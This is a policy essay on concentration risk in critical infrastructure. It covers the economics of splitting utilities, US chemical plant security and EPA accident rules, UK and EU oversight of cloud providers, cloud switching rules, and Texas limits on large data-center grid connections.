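In *The Relation Between Organizational Size and Technical Efficiency* (1983), Chilson studied eight utilities in Michigan and noted that economists had failed to find an ideal size. He thought this was partly because they mixed two kinds of saving. A technical saving means a company uses less fuel, labor or equipment to produce the same power. A pecuniary saving means it pays less for them, perhaps because it can bargain harder with suppliers.

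If a utility splits in two and loses a bulk discount, its customers may pay more and its suppliers earn more, but the country doesn't necessarily use more resources. Society may therefore lose nothing if part of a large company's reported efficiency disappears. This applies to AI too, since large buyers can often negotiate better prices for chips.

The technical savings from sharing reserves are larger, because unrelated shortages partly cancel out. But separate companies can keep most of these savings by agreeing to lend one another power, as American utilities did before deregulation.

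Trading over a wide area also saves money. If one region can produce extra power for $20 per megawatt-hour and its neighbor would otherwise spend $50, sending 1,000 megawatts across the border saves up to $30,000 an hour. Restricting long-distance sales, as Perrow proposes, would lose much of this saving until the lines could carry the power safely. His claim is therefore plausible for dividing ownership, provided the new companies keep sharing reserves and trading, but much less plausible for all his remedies together.

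Small power sources can save money in other ways. *Small is Profitable*, a book that argues for them, points out that they are usually at the customers' end of the network, where power losses are worst and new lines cost the most. If the book is right, spreading out some equipment would pay for itself. But a company can own thousands of small generators and direct them all with one AI system, so we can't infer the cost of dividing control from savings on equipment.

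Dividing control may cost less than dividing the grid. Several AI controllers could each manage a region and exchange offers of spare power, while the regions stayed connected. They would probably miss some savings that a single controller with a view of the whole grid could find. They would miss more if the best action in one region often depended on details in another. Researchers could measure the difference by simulating both arrangements over the same year of demand.

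### When the owner doesn't pay for the disaster

Even when splitting is worth its cost to society as a whole, the owner may lose money by it. A company pays the full cost of building several plants instead of one, but it seldom pays for all the harm an accident does. It can go bankrupt before it has compensated everyone, and governments often pay for rescue and rebuilding. Fines can also be far smaller than the gains from risky conduct, as they were for Enron in California.

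Suppose a single large plant costs $100 million a year and its accidents cause an average of $200 million in harm a year. Assume that the cost of splitting it follows the six-tenths rule, the harm from an accident grows with the square of the plant's size, and each small plant fails as often as a large one. The last column shows what the owner pays if it bears only a tenth of the harm. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

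| Number of plants | Capital cost | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 120 |
| 2 | 132 | 100 | 232 | 142 |
| 3 | 155 | 67 | 222 | 162 |
| 4 | 174 | 50 | 224 | 179 |

Society would do best with three plants, but the owner will build one. That choice saves the owner $42 million a year and exposes everyone else to an extra $120 million of expected harm. Even a careful owner that knows every figure in the table could make this choice.

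Dividing ownership helps close this gap only if each owner also has a smaller hazard. A small company has less money to lose, so if it runs a very dangerous plant, it will go bankrupt sooner and leave more of the harm to others.

An operator choosing AI models has the same incentive. In the earlier example, society would do best with three models. But if the operator bore only a tenth of the harm, a second model would save it $10 million a year and cost it $20 million, so it would buy just one.

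## Whether governments and firms will reduce concentration

Perrow expects companies to put profit before safety and regulators to give way to them, yet his plan needs those regulators to make companies store less and to break some of them up. Lewis Branscomb made this objection in his 2007 review for Issues in Science and Technology. He read Perrow as wanting a stronger, more centralized government and smaller, more scattered firms, but falling back on shrinking the targets because he recognized that those changes were politically out of reach. Branscomb argued that nobody will shrink the targets either if executives have other priorities and the government doesn't regulate.

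Branscomb proposed repairing trust between government and industry. A company can study its own weaknesses, but only the government has the intelligence to judge how likely an attack is. He thought threats to restructure whole industries would make firms less willing to cooperate. He also expected companies with global supply chains to find more business reasons over time to invest in resilience.

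One reply is that shrinking a target may take only one decision, whereas protecting it takes constant effort, such as nightly guards and regular inspections. After a sewage works replaces chlorine gas with bleach, its neighbors stay safer even if inspections stop. Perrow's plan may therefore need a determined government for only a few years, although Branscomb could still ask what would make a government determined for even that long.

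Stockton offered evidence that Congress sometimes acts against an industry's wishes. Perrow had argued that campaign money would compromise every attempt to reduce vulnerability, and he wanted public financing of elections or at least serious spending limits. Neither had happened by the summer of 2007, but both houses voted that year to stop federal officials from overriding stricter state rules on chemical plants. The Bush administration and chemical lobbyists had strongly opposed the change, while environmental and worker-safety groups supported it. Stockton suggests that its sponsor, Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey, won because he presented it to his colleagues as a matter of national security.

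Stockton calls this a hypothesis that needs more research. The Democrats had just taken control of Congress, which may explain much of the result, though their Senate majority was tiny. The vote also allowed states to be stricter but did not require any plant to store less. Appeals to national security tend to favor physical security measures, since a better fence seems to address the threat of terrorism as well as a smaller tank does. But a fence would not have prevented the accident at Festus, where a faulty hose burst.

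### Guarding chemical plants

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a program to protect chemical sites from attack. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes how the program worked and what happened after it ended. By 2023 it covered about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities. Owners of covered facilities had to write security plans that met 18 standards for things like fences, access and computer security, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

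These standards protected sites without requiring companies to reduce their stocks of dangerous chemicals. But officials chose the sites mainly by the quantity and concentration of those chemicals, which gave companies some reason to shrink their stocks in the hope of escaping the program.

The program's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023), but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, which then left for its summer recess. Congress had extended the program four times before with bipartisan support. The chemical industry opposed the lapse, and 3E, a company that advises on chemical regulation, reports that the main trade groups want the program back. Perrow's usual explanation, that industry money blocks safety laws, therefore doesn't fit this case, though his more general view that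 organizations fail in ordinary ways does.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the program, can no longer make sites report their chemicals, inspect them or enforce their security plans. It offered voluntary help instead, but its chemical security staff then fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025, and it stopped most on-site assessments.

Representatives of trade associations and six companies told GAO that they used to discuss their weaknesses openly, without fear of punishment, with CISA staff they had known for years. Regulation had evidently not prevented the cooperation that Branscomb wanted. But that cooperation depended on the government continuing to pay experienced people. Many of the CISA staff had left, and the companies' trust in the agency had declined. The cooperation was therefore at least as vulnerable to political neglect as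 Perrow's regulations would be.

Nobody knows how much danger the program's end has added. CISA has not assessed the effect, and GAO found the old inspection data too unreliable to analyze. The program had checked about 500,000 people with access to sites and found 13 on the government's terrorist watchlist, but we can't tell from this whether it prevented an attack. GAO recommended that CISA find a voluntary way to resume checking people against the watchlist, and DHS disagreed. Even if CISA followed the recommendation, the sites would hold the same quantity of chemicals. DHS estimates that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a site that uses high-risk chemicals.

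### Looking for safer processes

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a separate program to prevent chemical accidents, which covered 11,510 facilities in 2023. In 2024 it adopted a rule that came closer to Perrow's proposal. Refineries and chemical manufacturers with the more hazardous kinds of process would have to look for safer ways of working. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) sorts the possible measures into four kinds:

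- Inherently safer measures use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a milder one or simplify the process.
- Passive measures, such as dikes and blast walls, work without people or power.
- Active measures, such as alarms and gas sensors, detect trouble and respond to it.
- Procedural measures are working rules, such as a limit on how full a tank may be.

Most plants would only have to carry out the analysis. A group of 662 would also have to assess whether inherently safer changes were practicable and adopt at least one passive measure or something equally protective. This group consisted of plants within a mile of a similar plant, refineries that used highly toxic hydrogen fluoride, and plants that had recently had a reportable accident. Even these plants could have met the requirement by building a blast wall, without reducing their stock. The rule might have reduced the size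 of some hazards, but it did not require any plant to do so, and it did not address ownership or the control layer.

No plant has yet had to do any of this. The EPA first adopted a similar requirement in January 2017 and withdrew it in December 2019, before the deadlines arrived, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). The 2024 version gave plants until 10 May 2027, but in February 2026 the agency proposed withdrawing the requirement for existing plants. It would keep only the initial analysis, and only for newly built processes, but would extend it to every industry with processes in the most hazardous class. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) counts this as the fourth proposed change to the program in ten years.

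The EPA expected to issue a final rule in late 2026. The Office of Management and Budget lists the change as a proposal in its 2026 regulatory agenda, and the 2027 deadline stands until a final rule takes effect. If the agency finishes in time, it will have twice imposed this duty on existing plants and then withdrawn it before any had to comply.

In October 2026 the EPA also postponed a related Clean Water Act requirement that plants near water plan for their worst possible spill. The deadline moved from June 2027 to June 2030. These plans cover the response to a spill, not the quantity that could escape.

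The EPA estimates that the February proposal would save $235 million to $240 million a year, mostly because plants would not have to install new safety measures. It also points out that reportable accidents had already fallen from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Accidents at the kind of plants that faced the full requirement cost an average of $278 million a year over that decade, while compliance would cost those plants $209 million a year. The requirement would therefore have to prevent three-quarters of the harm to pay for itself, and the EPA knows of no data suggesting that it could prevent even half.

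That calculation leaves out the kind of accident Perrow worried about most, because no American plant had a disaster on the scale of Bhopal in those ten years. Suppose there were a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster costing $20 billion. That would add $200 million to the average yearly harm, and the requirement would pay for itself if it prevented about 44 percent of the total. Yet a ten-year record would have a nine in ten chance of containing no such disaster, so ten years of ordinary accidents cannot show whether the requirement is worth its cost. This example cannot show that either, since nobody knows the true chance of a disaster or how far safer processes would reduce it.

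The EPA also objects that recent data have not shown that the 2024 requirements reduce accidents, but the data could hardly have shown this when plants did not yet have to comply. The closest test is New Jersey, which has had similar rules. In 2019 the EPA compared accident rates and concluded that such rules would probably not work nationally. By 2022 it had decided that New Jersey's relevant industries had too few accidents, at most two a year, to support any conclusion.

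The EPA also argues that most accidents with effects beyond the plant's fence happened at facilities outside the group of 662. But that group had 27 percent of those accidents (91 of 335) while making up less than 6 percent of facilities in the program, so the 2024 rule at least targeted the right plants.

The EPA prefers to pursue individual plants that have accidents rather than impose a general duty. Six of the 43 refineries using hydrogen fluoride accounted for 89 percent of the group's accident costs. Some refineries already use safer alternatives, but changing a unit can cost $50 million to $900 million, and the agency thinks owners are in the best position to decide. It also warns that an unfamiliar process can bring new hazards. These points are reasonable, and past accidents help predict future ones, but a plant with a clean record may still hold enough poison for a catastrophe,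 and its owner would bear only part of the harm. Perrow criticized inspectors after Bhopal for judging plants by whether they had just had an accident, and the EPA's approach has the same weakness.

The American Chemistry Council, a leading trade association, wants the site-security program back. The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters* reports that the industry supports the EPA's proposal. It also reports that the council's representative told a hearing in March 2026 that members had reported a record low number of unplanned releases in 2024, down 22 percent since 2017. So the industry has accepted federal rules about guarding its plants much more readily than rules about redesigning them. Perrow would have predicted roughly this, and it suggests that Branscomb's cooperative approach would produce more protection than shrinkage.

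### Supervising cloud companies

Governments have also begun to regulate the cloud companies that banks and other businesses depend on. The UK's main step has been to supervise this concentration rather than reduce it. Since 13 July 2026, its financial regulators have jointly overseen units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties," meaning suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* (2026) reports a Treasury finding that two-thirds of British firms rely on these four companies' clouds.

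The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says the regulators can gather information from the four companies, assess how well they would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for them. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's statement *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the companies must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. They must also test their resilience and assess themselves regularly. Banks and insurers remain responsible for their own plans in case a supplier fails.

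This could change the control layer, but not the size of a data center or who owns it. If regulators learned of a link like the Redshift login check, which spread part of Amazon's October 2025 outage beyond Virginia, they could press the company to remove it. That would make a very large system easier to separate without breaking up its owner. Regulators could also compare the answers of all four companies, which no single customer can do.

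It is less certain that regulators would find such a link before it failed. Amazon's own engineers did not foresee how their programs would interact that night, and outside regulators will know the software less well. They may do better to ask what would happen if a given part failed for any reason, since they would not have to predict the fault.

Supervision might also increase concentration. A bank may feel safer with a supplier that the Bank of England supervises, and a small competitor cannot offer the same reassurance. The FCA points out that designating a supplier as a critical third party does not authorize it, but a cautious bank may give that distinction little weight. The arrangements are only months old, and there is no evidence yet about their benefits or this possible side effect.

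Their scope is also narrow, because the regulators oversee only the services these companies supply to finance. If a power company runs its control software in the same data center as a bank, this regime does not cover the power company's use of the data center. The first four companies designated are all cloud providers, but the law does not limit how many companies the Treasury may add. It could presumably designate an AI developer if enough banks came to depend on that developer's model.

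The European Union has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors named 19 critical suppliers, including units of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The act also requires a bank to consider, before it signs a contract for an important service, whether it would depend on a supplier it could not easily replace. British regulators have agreed to share information with their EU counterparts.

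Each bank has a reason to avoid relying too heavily on one company, but it looks mainly at its own position. If each of fifty banks decides that it could replace its cloud supplier within a few months, all fifty may sensibly choose the same one, and a single outage could still stop them all at once. Only someone with a view of the whole industry can see that risk, which is the best argument for having regulators look at it.

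### Helping customers to leave

Competition authorities have tried to make it easier for customers to leave the large cloud companies. In July 2025, after an inquiry, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that less than 1 percent of customers switched supplier in a year. It blamed the fees for moving data out of a cloud, the technical differences between clouds, and Microsoft's licensing terms, which can make its software more expensive to run on a competitor's cloud.

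Instead of ordering remedies itself, the inquiry recommended that the authority consider giving both companies "strategic market status," a legal designation that would let the authority set rules for how they treat customers and competitors. Such rules would address concentrated economic power, which Perrow thought allowed the other kinds of concentration, but would not require the companies to sell anything or build smaller data centers.

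The EU has gone further with its Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025. Cloud customers there need to give at most two months' notice to leave, and the supplier must normally complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for switching. Nobody can say yet how many customers will make use of that ban.

Easier switching does not necessarily reduce concentration. If a thousand companies move from Amazon to Microsoft, they are still part of a large target. Switching in 30 days is also far too slow to help in an emergency like Amazon's October outage, which lasted less than 15 hours. To keep working through a failure like that, a company needs an up-to-date copy of its system already running somewhere else.

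The Data Act helps less with using two clouds side by side. The customer may still have to pay for the data it sends between them, although the supplier can charge no more than its own cost. A company that keeps a standby copy pays that charge every month, along with the cost of the second system and the staff who maintain it. Cheaper transfers would make a second supplier more affordable, but many companies would still decide that an occasional lost day costs them less.

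A rule that let a utility move its records and settings from one AI vendor to another would strengthen the utility's bargaining position and keep it from being stuck with a vendor that was getting worse. The rule would not protect the utility from a sudden fault unless the second vendor's system was already tested and ready to take over.

### Limiting where data centers connect

Governments have come closest to controlling the size of data centers through rules on connecting to the grid. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, set new conditions for customers that want 75 megawatts or more. Developers must disclose whether they have requested a connection for the same project elsewhere in the state, so that the grid operator does not plan for demand that will never arrive. New sites of this size must also have equipment that lets the operator cut their power when supply runs short in an emergency.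 This makes the grid easier to protect but does not make data centers smaller.

Texas's pause on approvals in August 2026 is a blunter measure. It limits new demand on the grid while it lasts, but it does not shrink data centers that are already running or require developers to divide a planned campus into smaller ones. A developer can wait, build in another state, or generate its own power off the grid. A gigawatt of computing beside its own gas plant would not strain the public grid, but it would be just as large a target, with its power supply on the same site.

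Delays might still lead some companies to build several smaller sites wherever they can get power soonest. They might equally lead companies to crowd into the few places with strong transmission lines. No one has measured which effect is larger, and a pause that began in August could not have shown much by December.

These rules also have a limited purpose, which is to check whether the lines and power stations can supply a site. If they can, the grid operator has no reason to object that a fire, a flood or a drone could destroy everything there. A government that wanted smaller targets would have to limit the size of sites specifically to reduce that risk, for example by refusing to connect any site above 100 megawatts. A company planning a 1-gigawatt campus could then build ten sites in ten counties and still run them all with the same control software.
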